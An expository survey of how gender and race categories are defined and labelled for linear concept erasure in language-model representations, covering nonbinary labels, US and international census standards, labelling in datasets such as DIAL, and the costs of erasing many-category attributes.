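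But Hartmann's category of one specific person covers both people known to be nonbinary and people whose gender is unknown. This mixture can make a third label almost useless. Suppose men average (1, 0, 0), women (−1, 0, 0) and nonbinary people (0, −2, 0), while texts about people of unknown gender average (0, 0, 3) because their style is different. If one in five "they" texts is about a nonbinary person, the average for "they" is

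0.2 × (0, −2, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0, 3) = (0, −0.4, 2.4).

If the data vary equally in every direction, an eraser fitted on "he", "she" and "they" deletes the first coordinate and the direction of this average, which runs mostly along the third coordinate. All three labels then have the same average, but nonbinary people are still 1.97 from men and women, compared with 2 when the eraser is fitted on only "he" and "she".

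Neopronouns pose a further difficulty because many models split them into fragments. A model divides text into tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are rare. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) found in *Tokenization Matters* that a common tokenization method keeps "her" and "him" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em". When they gave each neopronoun form its own token and trained models on text containing neopronouns, the models produced the right pronoun in up to 58.4 percent of cases, compared with 14.1 percent after training with the usual fragments. The results for GPT-4o and Claude suggest that large models can handle fragments when generating text. Fragments are more likely to cause problems for an eraser, because a fragment such as "em" also occurs in many unrelated words, and a vector taken at that token may contain information about those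 words.

Later stages of training also change how models write about nonbinary people. Developers often fine-tune a model on good answers and then train it on human judgements about which of two answers is better. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), one method for the second stage. The researchers had 16 versions of Llama and Pythia models continue sentences such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and used a classifier to label whether each continuation was negative about the person. The table shows how many percentage points more often the continuations were negative for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse identities than for binary ones.

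| Model | Before either stage | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone narrowed the gap in three of the four models, although the change in Llama 7B is well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning followed by DPO widened it in three and left it unchanged in the fourth. The new negative passages were often about rejection or hardship. If the models' vectors carry the same associations, an eraser with a nonbinary label would remove some of those associations along with the identity. This would help stop a system from treating nonbinary people worse, but it could also remove information about hardship from texts where it matters.

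These models date from 2023, but later models still show the gap. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) compared male, female and nonbinary versions of the same cases. Most of the statistically significant gender effects involved the nonbinary version, and a male–female eraser is not designed to reduce those effects.

### One label for many identities

Even with plenty of accurate data, a third label would treat many identities as one. "Nonbinary" covers agender people, who have no gender, and genderfluid people, whose gender changes, among others. Dev and colleagues call a "monolithic third category" counterproductive and say that people experience it as harmful. By the coarse/fine rule, erasing such a label could also leave differences between agender and genderfluid people in place.

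A catch-all category can also consist mostly of one group. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* gives an example from the 2000 US census, in which 97 percent of the people who ticked "Other" for race also ticked "Hispanic". The paper compares keeping "Other" as a separate group in training data, reassigning its members to similar groups, and ignoring it. Keeping it separate often worked best for predicting employment, but reassignment did better for predicting income with two of the algorithms.

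Pronouns do not solve the problem, because they do not correspond one-to-one to genders. Of the 19 people in Dev and colleagues' survey, 16 used "they", five "she", three "he" and one "xe", and six used more than one set. Some nonbinary people use different pronouns at work and elsewhere. Tang and colleagues include a task in which a model must decide whether a person referred to as "xe" is male, female or nonbinary, and they count only "nonbinary" as correct. GPT-4o gave that answer for neopronouns 99.9 percent of the time. This shows that the model associates neopronouns with the nonbinary category when it has to choose, but not that a particular person who uses them is nonbinary.

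### Other ways to code gender

People could instead describe their own gender. Ovalle and colleagues used 50 self-identified genders in their test of preference training. An eraser could treat each term as a separate yes-or-no label and allow one person to have several. For each term, LEACE would then make the average representation of people who use it equal to the average for everybody. This approach would miss people who leave the question blank and terms too rare to estimate. People who combine two terms could still differ from the rest, even if neither term can be detected on its own. The labels would also go out of date for people whose gender changes.

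A fixed list with several nonbinary classes is easier to use and avoids some of the cancellation that occurs within a single nonbinary class. An eraser fitted on ten classes would remove up to nine directions and also protect "nonbinary" as a whole. It could still miss differences within a class and identities that aren't on the list. The small number of examples also limits how detailed the list can be.

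Pronoun-based coding labels each text by the pronouns it contains and makes no claim about the person's gender. The male and female labels in Bias in Bios already come from pronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) compares 22 language models using 11 pronoun groups: "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns. An eraser with these labels would remove up to ten directions and stop linear probes from predicting which pronouns a text uses. This is a good target if the concern is that a system treats a CV differently because it contains "xe". But the eraser would miss whatever else distinguishes nonbinary people who use "he" or "she", and the labels would group nonbinary "they" with "they" for people of unknown gender. The second use is common in models' writing. Shan and colleagues left "they" out of their stereotype tests because most models produced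 it so often that it would have skewed the results.

Pronoun labels are also easy to produce artificially. In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) trained a model to rewrite sentences about one person with "they" instead of "he" or "she", with errors in fewer than 1 percent of words. The model could rewrite a large set of biographies this way. An eraser fitted on the original and rewritten versions would capture the effect of the pronoun very accurately, but no other differences between real texts about nonbinary people and texts about other people.

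The last option is to leave gender unlabeled. Sun and colleagues say systems should not infer people's pronouns when nobody has provided them, which rules out guessing the missing labels. LEACE needs labels, so it could not be used. Rewriting the text before the model reads it would still remove pronouns and words such as "fireman", but names and other clues would remain. Without gender labels, nobody could check how much those clues reveal or whether the system treats nonbinary people worse.

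### Gender in official statistics

Official forms are one source of labels for people, and the options they offer vary by country. Canada's 2021 census asked for sex at birth and gender, with space to write in an answer. Statistics Canada counted 41,355 nonbinary people among nearly 30.5 million residents aged 15 and over, or about 1 in 740. To protect confidentiality in detailed tables, it often divides nonbinary people between two categories, "men+" and "women+". An eraser fitted on data grouped this way would have only two labels, with nonbinary people split between them as in the earlier example.

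New Zealand's 2023 census offered "another gender" next to male and female. The 2021 census in England and Wales had a voluntary question on gender identity, and about 30,000 people, or 0.06 percent of those aged 16 and over, wrote that they were nonbinary. In 2024 these estimates lost their status as accredited official statistics because some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

The US census offers only male and female, but some federal surveys began asking about gender identity, including the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey in 2021. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that defines sex as an immutable biological classification as male or female. It directs federal agencies to offer only those two options on forms that ask for sex and not to ask about gender identity. The Bureau of Justice Statistics then removed gender identity questions from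 the National Crime Victimization Survey. Researchers can use data collected under these rules to train an eraser with male and female labels, but the data has no labels for a nonbinary category.

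## Where do the race categories used in erasure come from?

Many race labels in US datasets come from an official list, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued it in 1977 and revised it in 1997 and 2024. Federal agencies must use its categories when they collect data on race, and employers and schools use them when they report to those agencies.

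### The US standard in 1977, 1997 and 2024

Jensen and Jones write in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States* that every US census since 1790 has asked about race, but the question has changed each decade. "Mexican" was a race in the 1930 census, and the full census did not ask about Hispanic origin until 1980. The 1977 directive gave all federal agencies the same categories for the first time. The Office of Management and Budget's *Standards for the Classification of Federal Data on Race and Ethnicity* (1994) traces the directive to a 1973 report on higher education for Chicanos, Puerto Ricans and American Indians, which deplored the lack of useful data. A committee of 25 members from federal agencies wrote the definitions. Agencies have since used the categories mainly to enforce civil rights laws, for example when they review voting districts or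 check whether minorities can get home loans.

The table compares the three versions, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the Department of the Interior's *Standards for Maintaining, Collecting, and Presenting Federal Data on Race and Ethnicity* (1997), and the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024).

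| Version | Main categories | Hispanic origin | People of several races | Middle Eastern or North African people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | Separate from race, or a fifth category in a combined list | One category only | White |
| 1997 | Five races: those of 1977, with Asians and Pacific Islanders now separate | Separate question wherever feasible | May choose several | White |
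| 2024 | The five races of 1997, plus Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African | One of seven equal categories in a single question | May choose several | Own category |

The versions also differ in who decides a person's category. The 1977 version put a person of mixed origin in the category that best matched "recognition in his community", so the choice depended on how other people saw them. A 1988 proposal would have required self-identification and added an "Other" category. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and large corporations opposed it, and some members of minority communities saw it as an attempt to reduce their official numbers. The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method, with identification by an observer as a fallback.

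The single question introduced in 2024 responds to how Hispanic people answered the separate race question. In the 2020 census, 43.5 percent of people who identified as Hispanic either gave no race or chose only "Some Other Race", a box that Congress requires on the census. Now "Hispanic or Latino" alone is a complete answer. Agencies must also offer detailed boxes such as Chinese, Asian Indian or Jamaican unless they get an exemption. These detailed answers have to add up to the seven main categories, so by the coarse/fine rule, an eraser fitted on the detailed groups would also protect the main ones.

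It is unclear who belongs in the new Middle Eastern or North African category. Some members of the public wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. But when the Census Bureau offered the category in a large test in 2015, only 12.6 percent of Armenian respondents chose it, while 79.0 percent chose White. Among Sudanese respondents, 8.0 percent chose it, and no Somali respondents did. Im, Passel and colleagues (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, estimate the population at 3.1 to 5.2 million in 2024, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language. Labeling a dataset by ancestry would therefore include different people than labeling it by people's own answers, and the eraser would match a different average.

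### Why an eraser for one version may fail on another

The 2024 list splits the old White category, but it also groups together some people whom the 1997 race question separated. Someone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" on the new question might have answered White or Black to the separate race question of 1997. An eraser fitted on the new labels may therefore not work for the old ones, as it would if the new list only split categories.

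Take 100 people, of whom 60 are white and not Hispanic, 20 are Black and not Hispanic, 15 are Hispanic and white, and 5 are Hispanic and Black. Suppose all the Hispanic people tick only the Hispanic box in 2024. Their representations average (0, 1) for the 15 and (0, −3) for the 5, while both non-Hispanic groups average (0, 0). The average for the Hispanic box is

0.75 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (0, −3) = (0, 0).

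All the 2024 labels then have the same average, and LEACE changes nothing. Under the 1997 race question, the 75 white people average (0, 0.2) and the 25 Black people average (0, −0.6), so a linear probe can still do better than a constant guess.

In interviews about the new question, around half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only the Hispanic box, although they had chosen both Hispanic and Black when they signed up for the study. However, the much larger 2015 test found no significant difference between the two formats in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos.

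Multiple answers raise another choice. The Office of Management and Budget describes three ways of tabulating them, and each would give an eraser different labels:

- **A yes-or-no label for each box.** A person who ticks White and Black counts in both groups.
- **A category for each combination.** Seven boxes allow 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations, most of which would be rare in an ordinary dataset.
- **One "Multiracial" category for everyone with several answers.** More than half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native may end up there, so the label with that name would leave most of them out.

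By the coarse/fine rule, an eraser fitted on every combination would also cover the other two sets of labels, but many of its averages would be unreliable.

### The standard in late 2026

The 2024 version remains in force. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) extended the deadline for agencies to bring existing data collections into line with it by six months, to September 28, 2029. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then extended the deadline for agencies' action plans to March 28, 2027. Until agencies switch, federal datasets can follow either the 1997 or the 2024 categories.

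The Census Bureau has dropped the new categories from the 2027 edition of its large yearly survey, the American Community Survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race and Ethnicity*. In September 2026 it also proposed limits on the questions in the census itself. The Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) calls race an "immaterial" personal characteristic that should not affect the count. The census would stop asking about race and ethnicity under the proposal, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

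The American Community Survey would keep its demographic questions (Axios, *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*, 2026), so neighbourhood data on race would still exist. But the survey is not a full count, and the census provides the benchmark. The campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026) lists 149,928 comments on the proposal by November 2, when the comment period closed. The Bureau must tell Congress by April 1, 2027 which topics the 2030 census will cover.

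### Other national lists

Other countries divide people differently. The 2021 census in England and Wales asked people to choose one of 19 ethnic groups, arranged under five headings. People of mixed background had options such as "White and Black Caribbean", and "Arab" came under "Other ethnic group". About three-quarters of the people under the "Asian" heading were Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi, while the US category includes much larger shares of Chinese and Filipino people. An eraser fitted on British data would therefore learn a different average for "Asian" from one fitted on American data.

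Brazil's census asks about "colour or race" and offers *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (of East Asian origin) and *indígena* (Indigenous). In 2022, 45.3 percent of people chose *parda*, the largest share of any category. A 2010 law combines *preta* and *parda* into one Black population, *negra*, for policies on racial equality. An eraser that uses the legal category as its label could leave differences between *preta* and *parda* in place.

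France's census records nationality and country of birth but not race. In 2007 the country's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use objective data such as these but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. Birthplace labels would put a Black person born in Paris in the same category as a white person born there. Similarly, the "Asian Indian" box on the US list covers people of every caste. India publishes official lists of disadvantaged castes, which vary by state, and plans to count all castes in its 2027 census for the first time since 1931.

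### How erasure datasets assign race

The datasets in erasure research have far fewer categories than these official lists, and in the three examples below nobody stated their own race. DIAL, the standard benchmark for race, consists of tweets labelled as African-American English or Standard American English. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* treats these two writing styles as the values of "race". It uses a 176,000-tweet version from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023), with equal numbers of tweets in each style and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets.

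The labels come from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), who studied 59.2 million tweets in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They looked up where each user had tweeted from and took the area's shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents from Census Bureau data. A statistical model then learned which words were associated with each group and estimated how much of a user's language belonged to each. DIAL turns these estimates into two labels. The official categories thus enter the labels through the census answers of each user's neighbours.

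KRaM, the eraser from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, also accepts numbers and vectors as labels, so it could in principle use all four estimated shares instead of two rounded labels. That would keep the Hispanic and Asian estimates, although they would still describe language and neighbourhoods.

*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses about 33,000 English tweets whose writers are labeled "white" or "other", as well as by gender, age and location. The data come from Huang and colleagues (2020), who ran profile photos through Face++, a commercial face-analysis program. The category "other" merges groups with little in common. The 1997 federal standard banned the word "nonwhite" from government reports, but it allowed "All Other Races" when only a summary distinction was appropriate.

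The third dataset labels words instead of people. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the gender method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to three race groups. They compiled word lists from published studies of stereotypes and trained vectors on about 56 million sentences by US users of Reddit. Their main edit increased the average cosine distance between race words and stereotype words from 0.892 to 0.925, where 1 means no association. They warn that lists based on US studies may not suit other countries. The dataset has no lists for Hispanic people, Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

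| Dataset | Race labels | What has the label | Who or what assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | African-American English, Standard American English | A tweet | An algorithm, from words and the racial makeup of neighbourhoods |
| Hate-speech tweets | White, other | The author of a tweet | An algorithm, from a profile photo |
| Lexicons of Manzini and colleagues | Caucasian, African American, Asian American | A word | The researchers, from published studies |

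Under the 2024 federal standard, agencies should collect people's own answers wherever possible. Otherwise, they may use an answer from someone who knows the person, existing records or an observer's judgement. They must also record the method they used so that users can judge the data's quality.

### When wrong labels matter

An eraser can tolerate many labelling errors if they are unrelated to the representations. Let Z be 1 for authors who would call themselves white and 0 for everyone else, and let Z′ be the label from the face-analysis program. Suppose the program mislabels a share a of the white authors and a share b of the others, and that within each group its mistakes have nothing to do with what people tweet. Then

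Cov(X, Z′) = (1 − a − b) Cov(X, Z).

The errors shrink the covariance but do not change its direction. LEACE uses only the direction, so unless a and b sum to 1, it makes the same edit as it would with the authors' own answers. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, for example, the covariance is half as large. In a real sample, a smaller covariance makes the direction harder to estimate, so the eraser needs more data. The program's mistakes may also be related to the tweets. If it often labels light-skinned Latinos as white, for instance, and they tweet about different things from other Latinos, the formula no longer holds.

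In DIAL, the errors are related to the representations by design, because the algorithm reads the words. A Black author who writes Standard American English will tend to get the label for that style. Suppose tweets in African-American English average (2, 1). Tweets in Standard American English by Black authors average (0, 1), and those by white authors average (0, 0). The first coordinate captures dialect, and the second captures other differences, such as topics. If Black authors wrote a fifth of the tweets labelled Standard American English, the average for that label is

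0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 0) = (0, 0.2).

The means for the two labels differ by (2, 0.8), which is mostly a difference in dialect. If the data vary equally in every direction, LEACE removes the component along this direction, and a test with the DIAL labels detects no remaining difference. But Standard American English tweets by Black and white authors are still 0.93 apart, compared with 1 before the edit. A good result on DIAL is therefore evidence that an eraser can remove dialect, but much weaker evidence that it can remove race.

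### The critique of race as a fixed attribute

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that fairness research wrongly treats race as a fixed attribute of individuals, however accurate the labels are. In their view, race is a relation between people that institutions create and maintain. They also point out that "race" can mean how people see themselves, which box they tick on a form, how others see them, or who their ancestors were. These can differ for the same person. The Afro-Latino participants who gave different answers at sign-up and on the new question are an example.

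Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning*, describe race in the US as a system of unequal statuses, with white at the top and Black as the stigmatised category. Segregation in housing and social life keeps this system going. They argue that a machine learning system that ignores race can't detect racial inequality, but one that uses racial categories helps to entrench them. They propose searching data for patterns of segregation with an algorithm that needs no race labels, and aiming for fairness between the groups it finds.

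Both arguments imply that an eraser trained on one list of categories removes only what is associated with one way of measuring race in one place and period. If the labels record how people describe themselves, the eraser may leave in place the signals that lead others to see them as Black. Even perfect erasure changes only the vectors. If a bank made the average representations of Black and white loan applicants equal, Black applicants would still have less wealth on average, partly because of segregation.

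The critique is less convincing as a reason to reject official categories altogether. The Office of Management and Budget calls them sociopolitical constructs and says they do not define race biologically, so using them doesn't imply that race is natural. An eraser could instead use the segregated groups that Benthall and Haynes propose as labels, but finding them requires data on where people live or whom they know, and a court may not recognise those groups in a discrimination case.

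### The case for coarse labels

Discrimination often relies on coarse categories. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs with names common among either white or Black Americans. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 percent more callbacks. The employers did not know whether an applicant's family came from Georgia, Jamaica or Nigeria. The two labels they acted on are a sensible target for erasure in a system that learns from such decisions.

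Coarse labels are enough only if the vectors reflect just how outsiders see Asian people in general, because all the groups within "Asian" then have the same average. But a language model can easily pick up associations with particular groups, such as Hmong refugees or Indian engineers, from text.

Coarse labels also have to match the categories people use when they discriminate, and an official list may not. Until 2024, US agencies counted Middle Eastern and North African people as White. Many public commenters told the Office of Management and Budget that this did not reflect these people's lives. If an employer rejects applicants with Arabic names, an eraser that uses the old White label puts those applicants in the same group as the people the employer favours. For this harm, a label based on the name would work better than the applicant's answer on an official form. Similarly, the DIAL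 labels suit a moderation system that wrongly flags African-American English, because the system reacts to the dialect whatever the author's race.

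## What is lost when an attribute with many categories is erased?

Splitting a category makes LEACE remove only slightly more from each representation. Erasing an attribute with two groups removes one direction, and erasing one with seven removes at most six, while a typical BERT vector has 768 dimensions. Larger losses occur because the averages of small groups are hard to estimate and because the directions that separate racial groups also carry other information. Erasers that block nonlinear probes remove far more than LEACE, even with only two categories.

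### Why k categories cost at most k − 1 directions

LEACE removes the directions in which the representation covaries with the labels, and each of the k categories contributes one.

If everyone belongs to exactly one category, the labels Z₁ to Zₖ add up to 1 for every person. A constant has no covariance with anything, so

Cov(X, Z₁) + Cov(X, Z₂) + … + Cov(X, Zₖ) = Cov(X, 1) = 0.

The last covariance is therefore minus the sum of the others and adds no new direction. Geometrically, two averages lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and k averages span at most k − 1 dimensions, or fewer if they line up. If people may tick several boxes and each box becomes a separate yes-or-no label, the labels no longer add up to 1, and erasing seven boxes can remove seven directions.

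The size of the edit follows from whitening, after which every direction has a variance of 1. Deleting one whitened coordinate moves each vector by the value it had there, measured from the average. The mean square of that value is the variance, which is 1. For an eraser that removes r directions, the average squared change in whitened units is therefore

1 + 1 + … + 1 = r.

In the earlier example with four points, LEACE removed one direction, and each whitened point moved a distance of 1.

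A whitened vector with 768 coordinates has a total variance of 768, so the share that LEACE removes is easy to calculate.

| Categories | Directions removed, at most | Share of whitened variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 127 (every combination of seven boxes) | 126 | 16.4% |

In the original units, the loss also depends on how much the data vary along the removed directions. Six high-variance directions can account for much more than 0.8 percent of the total variance.

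### Methods that repeat the projection

INLP repeats this loss in every round, because each round trains a classifier and deletes its weight directions. A classifier's weights can separate the categories well without pointing exactly along the differences between the category averages. Part of the difference then remains after the projection, and the next round has to remove it.

An experiment in *LEACE* compares LEACE with INLP at erasing part of speech, which has 18 categories such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations. LEACE removed 17 directions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, almost half of the vector's dimensions. After INLP, a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. With 80 categories, a single round of INLP could remove 80 directions.

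The number of directions removed is a poor guide to the damage, however. The same paper erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text was 0.69 bits per byte before the edit, and deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE raised it to 1.73. Another method, SAL, which also removes no more directions than necessary but does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Some increase is unavoidable, because predicting the next word requires information about whether it should be a noun or a verb. The difference between LEACE and SAL is better evidence of collateral damage, since both remove the same concept.

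### Small groups

A small sample gives a poor estimate of a group's average, as with the nonbinary label. In whitened units, each coordinate varies between people with a variance of about 1. The average of n people therefore has an expected squared error of 1/n on each coordinate, and over d coordinates this adds up to

d/n.

Suppose a group's true average lies 1 unit away from everyone else's, in vectors of 768 numbers. Estimating the group's average from three people gives a squared error of 768/3 = 256, so the error is 16 units long, 16 times the true difference. With 3,000 people, the squared error is 0.256 and the error is about half a unit long.

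The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then roughly 1/√(1 + d/n). Erasing the estimated direction leaves the part of the true difference that is perpendicular to that direction. The table assumes that the other groups are large and the whitening is accurate.

| People in the group | Length of the error | Cosine with the true direction | Gap left after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
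| 3 | 16.0 | 0.06 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 5.1 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Even with 3,000 examples, which give a mostly correct direction, erasure leaves almost half of the gap. A larger gap is easier to find, so with 3,000 examples a gap of 3 would also shrink to about 0.5. Longer vectors require more examples, so a model with 5,376 numbers per vector needs seven times as many as BERT for the same accuracy.

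None of this shows up in the data used to fit the eraser. A bad estimate also removes little other information, since one random direction contains only 1/768 of the whitened variance. The large groups are still protected, because the eraser removes the directions that separate them, but the small group gains almost nothing from having its own label.

An erased attribute can still leak on new data even when its categories are large and equal in size. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to remove language from the representations of two collections of Swiss legal documents, each with 2,784 texts in German, French and Italian versions. On documents not used for fitting, linear probes for language scored 0.577 for one collection and 0.644 for the other, where 0.5 is chance.

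Race data are often far less balanced. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) used 17,281 sentences from hospital notes, labelled with five race categories. The data included three Native American patients and no Pacific Islanders, so the study kept only White, Black and Asian. Keeping Native American as a fourth label would hardly have helped, because several sentences about the same patient are not independent examples, and an average over three patients would mostly reflect their particular illnesses and circumstances.

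### Race directions mixed with country, language and surnames

Correlations in the data, such as the one between gender and profession, are one source of collateral damage. Avitan and colleagues identify superposition as another. A model may store more concepts than it has dimensions, in which case their directions overlap.

The overlap determines the loss. Suppose that LEACE removes one whitened direction, and that the direction for another attribute has a cosine of c with it. The difference between that attribute's groups then shrinks to

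√(1 − c²)

of its former size. At a cosine of 0.8, only 60 percent remains. By contrast, if an attribute's direction is unrelated to race, deleting six directions out of 768 shortens the difference by only about 0.4 percent on average. Each extra category adds a direction that may overlap with something useful. A separate "Chinese" label, for instance, would probably overlap more with information about the Chinese language than a general "Asian" label does.

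Hu and colleagues looked for such mixtures in the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first used 9,900 machine-generated statements, many of them toxic, about minority groups to train linear probes to identify whether the target was Asian, Black, Latino or Native American. The probes were right 75 to 78 percent of the time. The probe weights for each group give a direction in the model, and the researchers checked which words in the model's vocabulary lay furthest along it.

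In Mistral, the top words for "Asian" included "China", "Korean" and "Taiwan", and those for "Latino" included "Mexico", "Salvador" and "Colombia". Individual neurons that wrote along these directions were often more specific. One Llama neuron aligned with the Asian direction favoured the surnames Li, Huang and Wang, and neurons linked to Native Americans in all three models favoured words such as "colonial". The direction for "Black" in Qwen had no clear meaning, as its top 20 words were mostly code fragments and unrelated words.

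The hospital notes show how much such a direction depends on the dataset. Some sentences state the patient's race, while others mention only a language or country. When Hu and colleagues trained probes on the second kind, the direction for "White" pointed towards words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" in all three models, because Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients. An eraser fitted on those sentences would remove information about Russia but little of the information that identifies most other patients as White.

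Hu and colleagues also had the models predict patients' race from the indirect sentences. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. For each model's most common type of error, they then reversed the output of the neurons they had linked to race. Reversing the neurons found from explicit mentions of race eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models. At the mildest setting, this corrected all the cases in Qwen, 75 percent in Mistral and about 80 percent in Llama. Reversing the neurons found from languages and countries worked less well, leaving some of the original errors. At the strongest setting, 63 percent of Qwen's answers were unusable.

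Hu and colleagues conclude that editing a small set of neurons cannot fully control this bias, because the models spread racial information over many units. The percentages for two of the models are rough, since Qwen made its most common error only 27 times and Mistral only 16. The experiment also reversed neurons instead of deleting a direction, so it does not measure the damage LEACE would do. But it suggests that an edit aimed at explicit racial terms can miss the same information when it comes from a language or a country.

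### The first method for several categories

In 2019, before LEACE existed, Manzini and colleagues found race directions by extending the gender word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues to sets with one word per category. For three religions, one such set is "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". Like the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, theirs finds the main directions of difference within the sets. The user chooses how many of these directions to remove.

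One set of three words gives at most two directions, in line with the k − 1 rule. Several sets can give more, because "mosque" and "muslim" do not differ from their Christian counterparts in exactly the same way. Whoever applies the method therefore chooses how many directions to remove, and the method does not guarantee linear guardedness.

The "hard" version of the edit neutralises and equalises words as the 2016 method does. The "soft" version applies one linear map to all words. The map is meant to shrink the components of neutral words along the chosen directions while keeping the similarities between words.

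The table gives Manzini and colleagues' bias score, the average cosine distance between words for the groups and words for stereotypes. A score closer to 1 counts as less biased.

| Attribute | No edit | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six changes were statistically significant, although the hard edit for race was the weakest (p = 0.03). The score is seriously flawed because it averages over groups. If "criminal" were at a distance of 0.8 from one group's words and 1.2 from another's, the average would be a perfect 1, even though the two groups differ greatly.

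Manzini and colleagues used three standard language tasks to check whether their edits made the word vectors less useful. The hard edit for race lowered the score for tagging parts of speech by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or by 0.017 when they retrained the tagger on the edited vectors. The same edit for religion lowered it by about 0.034 in both cases. The soft edit for race lowered it by only 0.001 after retraining. Scores for recognising names and for splitting sentences into phrases rose in every test, but some of these reported gains are impossible. For religion, the score for names started at 0.9971 and reportedly rose by 0.0103, which would put it above the maximum of 1. The researchers doubt that many of the changes in the three tasks are statistically significant.

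Clusters also survived the edit, as Gonen and Goldberg had found for gender. For each profession, Manzini and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest words leaned towards a given religion. For "muslim", the correlation between this count and the profession's own original lean was 0.858 before the edit. Removing one direction lowered it to 0.774, removing two lowered it to 0.715, and removing a third made almost no difference. For "jew", removing three directions lowered the correlation only from 0.767 to 0.736.

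The paper also acknowledges that having more than two categories makes it harder to see what the edit removes. Anyone can list the most extreme words at the male and female ends of a gender direction, but a subspace for three races has no such ends. Some of the words used to define the groups and stereotypes may also be subjective.

### A second look at the scores

A year later, Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, compared three methods for several categories by trying to remove associations with Christianity, Islam and Judaism from three widely used sets of word vectors. Besides Manzini and colleagues' score, they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether one group is closer than another to a set of words, such as unpleasant ones. A WEAT score of 0 means no difference.

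The two scores gave different results for the hard edit. On the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, WEAT fell from 0.395 to 0.001, but the distance between Manzini and colleagues' score and its ideal value of 1 fell only from 0.118 to 0.110. On the ConceptNet vectors, that distance grew from 0.0048 to 0.0062.

The two scores disagree because the hard edit places the words for the three religions at equal distances from neutral words. WEAT compares the religions with each other, so it shows little difference. All three can still be close to the word "violent", which the average distance counts as bias. WEAT is more useful when the concern is unequal treatment, and the average distance is more useful when the aim is to break the link between religion and violence altogether.

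Schlender and Spanakis instead recommend conceptor debiasing, which weakens the bias directions without deleting them completely. On word2vec, it lowered WEAT to 0.171 and the distance from 1 to 0.004. In a test with a sentiment classifier, however, words for Islam went from the most likely among the religions to count as negative to the least likely. The comparison covers only bias scores, so it does not show which method preserves the most other information.

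### The cost of stopping nonlinear probes

So far, little has been lost per category because LEACE equalises only the averages. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tries to make the categories' whole distributions match. It learns a projection that minimises a measure of the distance between them, and the user chooses how many directions to keep. The version in the table first applies a form of LEACE, then searches the remaining space for this projection. The results in the table are for BERT vectors of biographies, with small neural networks as probes.

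| Directions removed, out of 768 | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 1 (LEACE alone) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 168 | 86.3% | 76.7% |
| 268 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 518 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 618 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 718 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

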